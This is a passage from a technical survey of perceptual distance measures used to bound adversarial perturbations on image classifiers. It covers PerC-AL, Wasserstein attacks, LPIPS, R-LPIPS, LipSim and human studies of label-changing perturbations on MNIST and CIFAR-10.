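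Zhao and colleagues' main attack, PerC-AL, starts from the original image. At each iteration, it steps towards the attacker's chosen label if the network does not yet output that label, and otherwise takes a step that reduces the total colour distance, the L2 norm of ΔE over all pixels. It keeps the successful image with the smallest total. They also built PerC-C&W, which replaces the L2 penalty in the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (C&W, after Carlini and Wagner) with colour distance.

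They tested both on 1,000 photographs using the Inception V3 network. Every attack in the table succeeded on every photograph. DDN is an efficient attack that minimises L2.

| Attack | L2 norm | Largest change, in steps | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 |

PerC-AL's colour distance was about half of DDN's, but its L2 norm was 38% larger and its largest change was more than twice as large. The larger RGB changes also survived JPEG compression somewhat better and fooled other networks slightly more often. With high-confidence attacks, PerC-AL images fooled a VGG-16 network 7.2% of the time, against 5.7% for DDN.

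The colour distances in this table are doubtful. Rony and colleagues found errors in the published CIEDE2000 code for PerC-AL, which produced wrong values and wrong gradients. They confirmed this by running the code on standard test colours. With their own implementation, the median colour distance on ImageNet was 3.42 for PerC-AL and 0.63 for their attack. The RGB norms do not depend on the faulty code, so PerC-AL's perturbations did have larger RGB norms. It is uncertain how much PerC-AL reduced the colour difference, but a correct gradient would probably have reduced it further.

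Zhao and colleagues judged visibility from example images rather than a viewing study. They acknowledge that neither their perturbations nor ordinary RGB ones are well hidden in smooth areas of weak colour. The mid-grey values above suggest why, since there is no channel in which a large step is hard to see.

Colour distance also does not depend on how the changes are arranged. Raising a pixel in the grey picture by 8 steps gives nearly the same ΔE as lowering it by 8, so the brightening, the noise and the letter A have nearly the same total. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by multiplying ΔE by 1 − σ, where σ measures local texture on a scale from 0 to 1. This weighting moves changes from smooth areas into textured ones, but it has no effect on a plain picture.

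### The cost of moving light

Wasserstein distance treats brightness as a quantity that can move between pixels. Scale two images so that each has a total brightness of 1, and let Π_ij be the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns image x into image y:

W(x, y) = min Σ Π_ij C_ij, where Σ_j Π_ij = x_i and Σ_i Π_ij = y_j.

C_ij is the distance between pixels i and j. Moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel gives a weighted distance of 0.1, and so does moving 1% by ten pixels.

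Consider a 32 by 32 colour picture that is mid-grey except for a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 tall. Moving the line one pixel to the right changes 120 values by 0.5 each. The L2 norm of the change is 5.5, eleven times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The line's extra brightness is 1.9% of the picture's total and moves one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.019. If the line moves ten pixels instead, the L2 norm is still 5.5, but the Wasserstein distance rises to 0.19.

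The earth mover's distance that failed in Sen and colleagues' experiment ignores position because it compares histograms of pixel values. Moving the line, or even shuffling all the pixels, would give a distance of zero. The experiment is therefore not evidence against the version that includes position, although the names of the two measures are often used interchangeably.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, used this distance as an attack budget. Their attack is projected gradient descent, but returning an image to the permitted set is itself an optimisation problem with a variable for every pair of pixels. They made it manageable by solving an approximate version and by allowing brightness to move only within a 5 by 5 neighbourhood. With a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, they found:

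| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7% | 3% |
| Certified against L-infinity changes up to 2/255 | 66% | 61% |
| Adversarially trained on Wasserstein attacks | 80.7% | 76% |

With a budget of 0.01, the attack made the ordinary network misclassify a quarter of the images. On MNIST, where the digits are bright strokes on black, the attack needed much more movement. It succeeded on half the digits at a budget of 0.5 and on 94% at 1.0.

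The accuracies under attack are upper bounds, and they may be loose for the two more robust networks. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computed the distance exactly and found that Wong and colleagues' approximate method kept images within the budget, as they claimed, but always left them much closer to the original than the budget allowed.

A change with a small Wasserstein distance can still be visible. If alternate pixels in a plain mid-grey picture are raised and lowered in a checkerboard, each bright pixel can take its extra light from a neighbour, so a budget of 0.1 allows changes of about 25 steps, three times the L-infinity budget of 8/255. Conversely, some faint changes have a large distance. If a 224-pixel-wide picture is half white and half black, fading both halves towards grey by 8 steps moves 3.1% of the light about 112 pixels, which gives a Wasserstein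 distance of 3.5. The scaling step also removes changes in overall brightness, so the distance between a picture and a copy at half its brightness is zero.

The budget of 0.1 doesn't allow every small movement either. Shifting the picture of alternating black and white columns by one pixel moves nearly all its light, a change of about 1 by this measure.

The permitted set is convex, which helps attacks, but Wong and colleagues explain why common certification methods fail on it. Those methods calculate the range of values each pixel could take and track these ranges through the network. In a plain grey CIFAR-10 image, each pixel holds 1/1,024 of the light, so emptying one into its neighbour adds about 0.001 to the measured distortion. If the limit is 0.1, any single pixel can become black or white, so its range covers every possible value. The attacker could empty only about a hundred pixels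 at once, but treating each pixel's range separately ignores that restriction. In 2019, Wong and colleagues left open whether efficient certification could avoid such ranges.

### Combining several measures

Each measure misses different kinds of distortion, so some attacks combine measures or add penalties of their own. Nafi and colleagues describe the Semantic Similarity Attack on High-frequency components (SSAH) as using wavelets to penalise low-frequency changes, which pushes the perturbation into fine detail that people see less easily. On the grey picture, this reverses SSIM's ranking. SSIM gives the uniform brightening an almost perfect score and the coin-toss noise a poor one, but after one round of a wavelet transform, all of the brightening's energy lies in the penalised band, compared with only about a quarter of the noise's. Switching between these measures therefore changes the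 kind of distortion an attack produces as well as the amount.

DASH, the framework from Nafi and colleagues, combines attacks and measures. It runs ten existing attacks, most of them designed for norm budgets, and takes a weighted average of the images they produce. It then repeats the process on the result, usually for three stages. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

1.3 × (confidence in the correct label) + 1.0 × (1 − SSIM).

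This trades distortion against the network's confidence instead of setting a fixed limit on distortion, so lowering confidence by 0.1 compensates for a drop of 0.13 in SSIM. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, the attack succeeded 51.9% of the time with a single stage, at an SSIM of 0.985, and almost every time with five stages, at an SSIM of 0.929.

Nafi and colleagues score the finished images with SSIM, LPIPS (a learned distance) and FID (which compares the statistics of two sets of images). Lower LPIPS and FID scores are better. The success rates are averages over five conditions, one with no extra defence and four in which software cleans the image first. Both networks are adversarially trained.

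| Dataset and attack | Success | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, C&W | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.0153 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-100, DASH | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 78.7% | 0.954 | 0.0206 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10, DASH | 99.6% | 0.932 | 0.0161 | 50.9 |

DASH clearly succeeds more often than C&W, mostly because its images remain adversarial even after the cleaning software processes them. DASH distorts images less by LPIPS on both datasets, but C&W distorts them less by FID on CIFAR-100 and by SSIM on CIFAR-10, even though DASH optimises SSIM.

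Changing the measure in the training objective made little difference. When Nafi and colleagues replaced SSIM with LPIPS on the CIFAR-100 network, success stayed near 100%, but the LPIPS distance worsened from 0.0139 to 0.0155, even though training now optimised it directly. One likely reason is that training can only reweight ten fixed attacks, so the objective has limited control over the final pixels.

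The norm limits inside DASH are also looser than they look. Several of its component attacks have an L-infinity limit of 7/255, but each stage starts from the previous stage's output. If the limit resets at each stage, three stages could change a pixel value by up to 21/255. It would take a test with human viewers to settle whether such changes are less noticeable than those of a single attack at 8/255, but the evaluation relies on computed scores.

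## Distances learned from human judgments

SSIM and the colour-difference formulas are based on researchers' assumptions about what matters in a picture. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) relies more on data. Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). They built it from networks already trained to classify photographs and adjusted it to match a large set of human comparisons of images.

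### How LPIPS compares two images

LPIPS passes both images through a network such as AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Each layer of the network divides the image into a grid and produces a list of numbers at every grid position, one for each channel. A channel responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge in one direction. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Divide the list at each position by its L2 norm, which gives ŷ for the original and ŷ₀ for the altered image.
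2. Subtract one from the other and multiply each channel's difference by that channel's weight.
3. Square the results and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add the layers together.

For layers l of height H_l and width W_l, with channel weights w_l, the distance is

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_hw − ŷ₀_hw)‖₂²,

where ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

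Suppose a layer has two channels, and at one position their values change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The normalised lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so each channel differs by 0.2. With both weights at 1, this position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. With a weight of 0.5 on the second channel, it contributes 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) contributes nothing, because the normalised lists are the same.

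This distance, unlike a norm, depends on the original photograph and on how the changed pixels are arranged. But the averaging in the last step has the same drawback as in SSIM. If one position in a hundred changes, the layer contributes 0.0008 instead of 0.08, however obvious the change is at that position.

### The human comparisons

Zhang and colleagues showed people image patches of 64 by 64 pixels, each with two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 judgments online. The distortions, none of which was an adversarial perturbation, included noise, blur, compression, shifts and warps, as well as the outputs of 96 small networks and of real programs that sharpen, enlarge or colour images.

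"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric" fits the weights by training a small network to predict people's choices from the two distances. Training left AlexNet unchanged and adjusted only the weights applied to its 1,152 channels, about half of which ended up at zero.

A measure's score on each comparison is the share of people who agree with its choice. If four of five people prefer one version, choosing that version scores 80%. A person who chooses it 80% of the time would score 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, on average. The table gives the scores in per cent.

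| Measure | Standard distortions | Network distortions | Real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network | 60.5 | 80.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| People | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Guessing would score 50%, so L2 closes 55% of the gap between guessing and human performance, and LPIPS closes 83%. Most of LPIPS's improvement over L2 comes from AlexNet's training on photographs. Training on the human judgments added only 0.9 percentage points overall, and 0.3 on the real programs.

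When Zhang and colleagues retrained the whole of AlexNet on the human judgments, its score on the two kinds of distortion used in training rose to 80.6%, but its score on the output of the real programs fell to 64.3%, below that of the unfitted network. A learned distance can therefore match human judgments well on the kinds of distortion it was trained on and less well on others, and LPIPS was not trained on adversarial perturbations.

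DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares whole pictures. According to *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023), DreamSim joins the outputs of three newer networks (DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP) into one list of numbers f(x) per image. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. DreamSim's developers adjusted the networks using NIGHT, a dataset in which people chose which of two variations was more similar to a reference image. DreamSim agrees with 96.2% of those choices. That figure is not comparable with LPIPS's 69.8%, which comes from different pictures. Judging which variation is more similar is also a different task from detecting a faint change, so a high score on NIGHT is weak evidence that DreamSim measures visibility.

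### LPIPS as a budget

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed replacing the norm budget with a learned one. Ideally, an attacker could make any change that people cannot see. Since nobody can compute that set, they approximate it with the neural perceptual threat model, which allows any altered image x̃ with

‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here φ(x) contains all the normalised activations, scaled for the size of each layer. This distance is the square root of LPIPS with every channel weight set to 1.

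For a small perturbation δ, φ(x + δ) − φ(x) is approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ at x. The distance is then about √(δᵀJᵀJδ), a weighted L2 norm. The frequency-weighted norms described earlier have the same form, but here the weights depend on the photograph and the position within it.

Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks for this budget. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) follows PGD but moves in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the classifier's error. This favours directions that hardly change φ. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) maximises the error minus a penalty, λ · max(0, distance − ε), and raises λ tenfold whenever the result exceeds the budget.

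In the visibility test, participants saw two pictures for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the pictures were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs and called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which is the baseline for the figures below. StAdv is the warping attack by Xiao and colleagues, and the JPEG attack alters the coefficients that JPEG files store.

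| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8/255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (2.4, 4.7 and 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The average AlexNet distance for each attack correlated strongly with how often people noticed the attack (r = 0.94). Even an untrained network did better than L2 on this test. The correlation is good evidence that the AlexNet distance puts different kinds of attack on a roughly common scale, which norms do not.

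The correlation is weaker evidence that a distance limit controls the visibility of each image's changes. It uses averages, which hide differences between individual images, and the budgets cover a fourfold range, so much of the variation is in strength. In the last two rows, PPGD and LPA had the same limit of 0.5 on the same distance, but people noticed LPA three times as often. PPGD may not have used its whole budget, but a limit of 0.5 still allowed changes that a quarter of viewers noticed in one second.

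### Robustness to attacks not seen in training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on images altered by a faster version of LPA. The attack can measure distance using AlexNet or the classifier being trained. Laidlaw and colleagues compared PAT with ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using the medium budgets from the viewing study. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstood all five attacks.

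| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

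PAT used none of these five attacks in training, yet its networks withstood all of them together more than twice as often as the best norm-trained network. The version with AlexNet's distance did this and was no less accurate on unaltered images than the L2-trained network. Its advantage over the L2-trained network came almost entirely from withstanding warps and recolouring.

Laidlaw and colleagues also report that PAT raised average accuracy on unseen attacks by about 15 percentage points. This appears to be an overestimate, because they seem to have divided the L2-trained network's total over its four unseen attacks by five. Dividing by four gives an average of 39.2%. PAT with its own distance averages 48.6% on the same four attacks, about 9 points higher.

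On CIFAR-10, a network trained by PAT with AlexNet's distance classified 27.8% of images correctly under all four attacks tested. L2 training reached 4.0%, and training directly on all four attacks reached 21.4% with about four times as much computation. But PAT's accuracy on unaltered images fell to 71.6%, compared with 85.0% for L2 training. Under L-infinity attacks with the usual budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 28.7%, compared with 49.0% for a network trained on that budget. Training on the norm is therefore better when only small-norm attacks matter.

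Some of PAT's advantage also came from a larger effective budget, because its fast training attack can exceed the distance limit. When Laidlaw and colleagues forced the attack back within the limit on CIFAR-10, the version of PAT that uses its own distance fell from 21.9% to 5.8% against all four attacks together. Its average accuracy on the four attacks fell only from 45.6% to 41.4%. Larger budgets alone do not produce broad robustness, since training on warps of twice the usual size left the score against all four attacks together at 0.2%.

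PAT also gave little protection against LPA, the strongest attack within its own budget, which reduced the best ImageNet-100 network's accuracy to 2.4% at a limit of 0.5. People noticed a difference in only 27% of LPA pairs at that limit, so many successful LPA attacks probably went unnoticed.

### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS is a neural network, so an attacker can target it just like a classifier. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this on 12,227 of the human comparisons that Zhang and colleagues had collected, keeping only cases in which all five people had chosen the same picture as closer to the original. They then altered that picture slightly until the metric ranked the other one closer.

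FGSM could move each value by up to about 6.4 brightness steps, and PGD by up to 3.8. A third attack could change only one pixel. The table gives the share of comparisons that each attack reversed, counting only those where the metric originally agreed with people. WaDIQaM-FR and DISTS are other learned metrics, and DISTS compares texture as well as structure.

| Metric | Agreement before the attack | FGSM | PGD | One pixel |
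|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

The successful PGD attacks on LPIPS with AlexNet had an average root-mean-square change of only 1.3 brightness steps. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye, without testing viewers, that the changes were imperceptible. This is plausible for PGD but less so for the one-pixel attack, since a single altered pixel in a 64 by 64 patch can be a visible dot.

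A reversal is not always a serious fault. L2 is about as stable as a distance can be, because a perturbation δ can change an L2 distance by at most ‖δ‖₂. PGD still reversed 24% of L2's rankings, which can only have happened where the two pictures were almost equally far from the original. The fairest way to measure LPIPS's fragility is therefore to compare its reversal rate with L2's. Under PGD, LPIPS's rate was over three times as high.

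An attacker doesn't always need access to the metric being attacked. Ghildyal and Liu built 2,726 subtle warps that reversed the rankings of LPIPS with AlexNet, then tested them on other metrics. The warps alone reversed 6% of the rankings of LPIPS with VGG. Adding 20 PGD steps against AlexNet raised this to 43%. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) averages LPIPS over many random transformations of the images to make it harder to attack, but the warps still reversed 21% of its rankings.

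All these attacks increase the measured distance between a picture and a nearly unchanged version of it. An invisible change could therefore hide a copy from a program that searches for copied images. It also means that an LPIPS budget excludes some changes nobody would see. Training within the budget may leave the network open to those changes, which could be one reason why PAT did worse than L-infinity training at 8/255.

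An attacker who wants a visible change to pass as small needs the opposite, a change that people notice but that hardly affects φ. The reversal rates don't show how easy such changes are to find. The viewing study by Laidlaw and colleagues is better evidence, because LPA searches within the distance limit and viewers noticed a substantial share of its results.

### More robust metrics

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) applied adversarial training to LPIPS in *R-LPIPS*. While fitting the metric to the human comparisons, they perturbed one of the two distorted patches to maximize the error. The table compares agreement with human judgments before and after a PGD attack at 8/255 on one of the patches.

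| Test set | LPIPS | LPIPS attacked | R-LPIPS | R-LPIPS attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distortions | 74.6% | 64.2% | 70.9% | 66.3% |
| Network distortions | 83.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 75.2% |
| Enlarged images | 71.4% | 58.9% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| Coloured images | 65.5% | 58.7% | 65.6% | 58.0% |

R-LPIPS improved agreement under attack by 2 to 5 percentage points on three of these test sets and slightly reduced it on the fourth. It is more robust than LPIPS overall, but attacks still lower its agreement considerably.

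Ghazanfari and colleagues also searched for L-infinity changes of up to 0.05 that give a large LPIPS distance. Nearly all the ImageNet-100 images they altered had an LPIPS distance above 0.5, while R-LPIPS gave the same images small distances. They consider the changes nearly imperceptible, so they count the large LPIPS distances as errors. But on a scale of 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is almost 13 brightness steps, and people in the earlier study noticed 39% of L-infinity attacks at 8 steps. Some of the changes were probably visible, and if so, the small R-LPIPS distances may be the worse error.

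LipSim aims for a guarantee. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues trained a network to imitate DreamSim, using layers that make it 1-Lipschitz. This means that changing the input by δ never changes the output by more than ‖δ‖₂. They also scale every output to length 1, so the distance is d(x, y) = 1 − ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩. Then

|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| = |⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(y)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

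The table gives agreement with the choices in NIGHT when an attacker perturbs the reference image within an L2 budget.

| Metric | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DINO alone | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% | 6.4% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

LipSim matches human judgments about 10 percentage points less often on unaltered images but is far more stable under attack. DreamSim matches them slightly more often than DINO does but is much easier to fool, so agreement on unaltered images is a poor guide to reliability under attack.

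LipSim can also certify that a ranking will not change. If x₀ and x₁ are the two variations, the certified L2 radius is

R = |d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)| / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂.

For example, if the two distances are 0.30 and 0.12 and the outputs for the variations are 0.6 apart, no perturbation of the reference with an L2 norm below 0.3 can reverse the ranking. The version of LipSim in the table is certifiably correct on 62.9% of comparisons at a radius of 0.14, 35.4% at 0.28 and 11.2% at 0.42. Training for a larger margin between the two distances raised these figures to 66.4%, 44.9% and 23.5%, but lowered agreement on unaltered images to 82.9%. The certificate probably understates the model's robustness, because the first version was still correct 82.9% of the time under an attack at a radius of 0.5.

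These radii are very small. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.42 spread evenly over the picture changes each value by 0.28 of a brightness step, a change that rounding would erase. The formula cannot give a radius R above 1, because the difference between the distances equals |⟨f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₀)⟩|, which is never more than ‖f(x₁) − f(x₀)‖₂. By comparison, the 4/255 budget allows L2 norms of up to 6.09.

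LipSim's guarantee is also stated in the L2 norm, which learned distances are meant to replace. Because f is 1-Lipschitz and its outputs have length 1, the distance between x and x + δ is at most ‖δ‖₂²/2. On a plain grey picture, a dot of 2 by 2 pixels, 25 steps brighter than its surroundings, has an L2 norm of 0.34, so its LipSim distance cannot exceed 0.06. Noise of one step on every value has a norm of 1.52, so the bound allows a distance of up to 1.16, although the dot is probably easier to see. The certificate guarantees that a ranking is stable under small L2 changes, but not that it matches what people see.

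### Choosing a network and a threshold

An LPIPS limit means little without the network and the version of the formula used to compute it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances from AlexNet were about twice those from a ResNet-50, so they treated 0.5 with AlexNet as comparable to 0.25 with the ResNet-50. With equal channel weights, a distance of 0.5 in their version of the formula is 0.25 in the original squared form.

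Changes become visible gradually as the distance grows. *R-LPIPS* takes 0.5 as the point above which people can see a difference and credits this to Laidlaw and colleagues. But in their study, people noticed only 9% or 27% of the changes, depending on the attack, when the distance was limited to 0.5, and 25% or 45% when it was limited to 1. An evaluator could choose the distance at which a stated share of viewers notice a change, but that distance would apply only to similar pictures, attacks and viewing times.

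*R-LPIPS* also reports that attacks bounded by its own metric reduced PAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.2%, compared with 9.8% for attacks bounded by LPIPS at the same limit of 0.5. Since R-LPIPS gives smaller distances to many of the same changes, its limit of 0.5 may allow larger perturbations. Without viewers' judgments of both sets of images, the comparison can't show whether the attack is better or is just allowed to change the images more.

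The score can also depend on how the attack enforces the limit. LPIPS lacks the exact formulas that norms have for bringing an image back within the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximations with PPGD on the same PAT-trained network and measured 45.2% accuracy with one and 28.7% with the other.

When the classifier under attack also supplies the distance, its weaknesses affect the test. An attack changes the classifier's internal activations, and the distance measures that change. A faint perturbation that disrupts the classifier can therefore count as large and fall outside the budget. PGD noise counted as large in Sen and colleagues' test of Inception features. Laidlaw and colleagues ran LPA on one PAT-trained network with distance limits chosen to be comparable. The network's accuracy was 39.6% when it supplied its own distance and 4.2% when AlexNet supplied it. They used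 AlexNet for all their main evaluations, partly so that every classifier faced the same budget.

A separate network reduces this circularity but may not remove it, because perturbations built on one network often fool others. A metric with no neural network avoids shared features altogether. Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, compute a distance by solving a weighted least-squares problem for each image, without prior training or human judgments. An attacker could still optimise against such a metric, as Ghildyal and Liu did against L2 and SSIM, so it would need the same tests with human viewers.

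## Small perturbations that change what an image shows

A change to an image is label-preserving if people still give the image its original class, whether or not they can see the change. Fog over a photograph of a dog is easy to see, but the picture still shows a dog. An invisible change can also alter the label. If a handwritten 3 is turned into a 5 in 255 equal steps, no pixel value moves by more than 1/255 in any step, so nobody could tell neighbouring pictures apart. The first picture is a 3 and the last is a 5, so at one of these invisible steps "3" must stop being the majority answer, which changes the label.

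A small perturbation can change what an image shows only if the image is already ambiguous. A clear digit has to change visibly before people read it as a different one, so a perturbation budget meant to preserve labels can be larger than one meant to hide the change.

Borji defines an adversarial example by labels alone. If f(x) is the network's answer for image x and g(x) is the correct label, the altered image x′ is adversarial when g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x). This definition covers visible changes such as blur and rotation, but someone has to determine g(x′) for every altered image. Benchmark designers avoid that work by assuming that every image within the norm budget keeps its label. Where the assumption is false, the benchmark counts a correct answer as an error.

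### How a large radius forces errors

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define ε*(x) as the norm of the smallest change that makes people assign x to a different class. Changes that only make the image unreadable do not count. Suppose x has label y and the budget ε is larger than ε*(x). Then:

1. The norm ball of radius ε around x contains an image that people assign to another class.
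2. A network that is robust over the whole ball gives every image in it the label y.
3. The network therefore mislabels that image.

A network that labels the image as people do avoids this error but fails the benchmark's robustness test at x, so no training method can produce a network that both matches people's labels and passes the test.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple network that turns every MNIST pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white before classifying the digit. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so hardly any L-infinity change below 0.5 affects the result. But an attacker can add grey strokes of brightness 0.45 to an image of a 1 so that people read it as a 4. The network erases the strokes and still classifies the image as a 1.

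Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault, because the test set contains no digits with grey strokes. Training doesn't reveal it either, as long as the balls around images of different classes don't overlap. The 7 and 9 that Goodfellow compared are 0.996 apart in L-infinity, so a network can be robust at both up to a radius of almost 0.5, even if people change their answer at a much smaller radius.

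Tramèr and colleagues make the same point with an artificial task. One feature, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, defines the true label. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign in the dataset. A network that uses only the second feature is accurate on the dataset and withstands any L-infinity change below 1. But changing the first feature by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse the true label, and the network's output stays the same. They suggest that MNIST has features like the second one, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in the dataset but has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

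A smaller radius avoids these errors but leaves out harmless changes. In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues, removing the tennis ball from an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry is a change with an L2 norm of 23.2, while a nearly imperceptible perturbation of the same photograph has a norm of 24.3. Any L2 radius large enough to allow the imperceptible perturbation therefore also allows removing the ball. The usual ImageNet budget excludes both changes because it allows only much smaller L2 norms.

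### Invariance attacks on handwritten digits

An invariance attack changes an image's correct label while the network's answer stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues built such attacks for MNIST without using any network's gradients. For each digit, their program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits to find the closest match. In the L-infinity version, it then moved every pixel towards that match by up to 0.3. In the L0 version, it grouped the pixels that differed most into clusters and copied only the clusters needed to make the new digit convincing. Successful L0 attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

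Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. In their 2020 paper, the same five researchers added a budget of 0.4 and reported how often networks agreed with people on the digits whose label had changed:

| Attack | Digits that people relabelled | Ordinary network agrees with people | Network adversarially trained at 0.3 agrees |
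|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The success rates depend on the rule for deciding that a label has changed. Jacobsen and colleagues count 48 successes for L0 and 14 for L-infinity at 0.3 when at least 70% of viewers must agree on the new digit. The higher figures of 55 and 21 appear to count any digit whose most common answer changed. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the 55 to the 70% rule, but they also report 34 digits that kept the original label and 18 without consensus, for a total of 107 out of 100.

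The comparison between networks also depends on which ordinary network is used. The 2019 paper's ordinary network matched people's labels on 54% of the relabelled L0 digits and none of the L-infinity ones, no better than the adversarially trained network. A later test gives stronger evidence. Tramèr and colleagues trained one design at a range of budgets, and the network matched people's labels on the relabelled digits less often as the training budget increased.

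The researchers also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of MNIST test digits, no L-infinity change of up to 0.4 can alter its correct answer. On the 100 automatic attacks at 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. One researcher then altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit, and people gave 88% of them a different label. The network agreed with people on these digits 12% of the time.

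A network that always repeated the original label would score the last two agreement rates, since people kept that label on 63% and 12% of the digits. The certificate is therefore correct, but the 87% should not be read as accuracy on every image within the budget.

A change of 0.4 is 102 brightness steps, almost 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to changes this large. They also cite warning signs outside MNIST, including a change of 16/255 that makes a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print. Their human study, however, covers only digits.

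### The human ceiling on CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the standard budget of 8/255. Their network, which tops the CIFAR-10 results listed earlier, has 73.71% robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it already got wrong without the attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low.

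The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong label, so the attack had made the image look like another class. The rest showed no clear object.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
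|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

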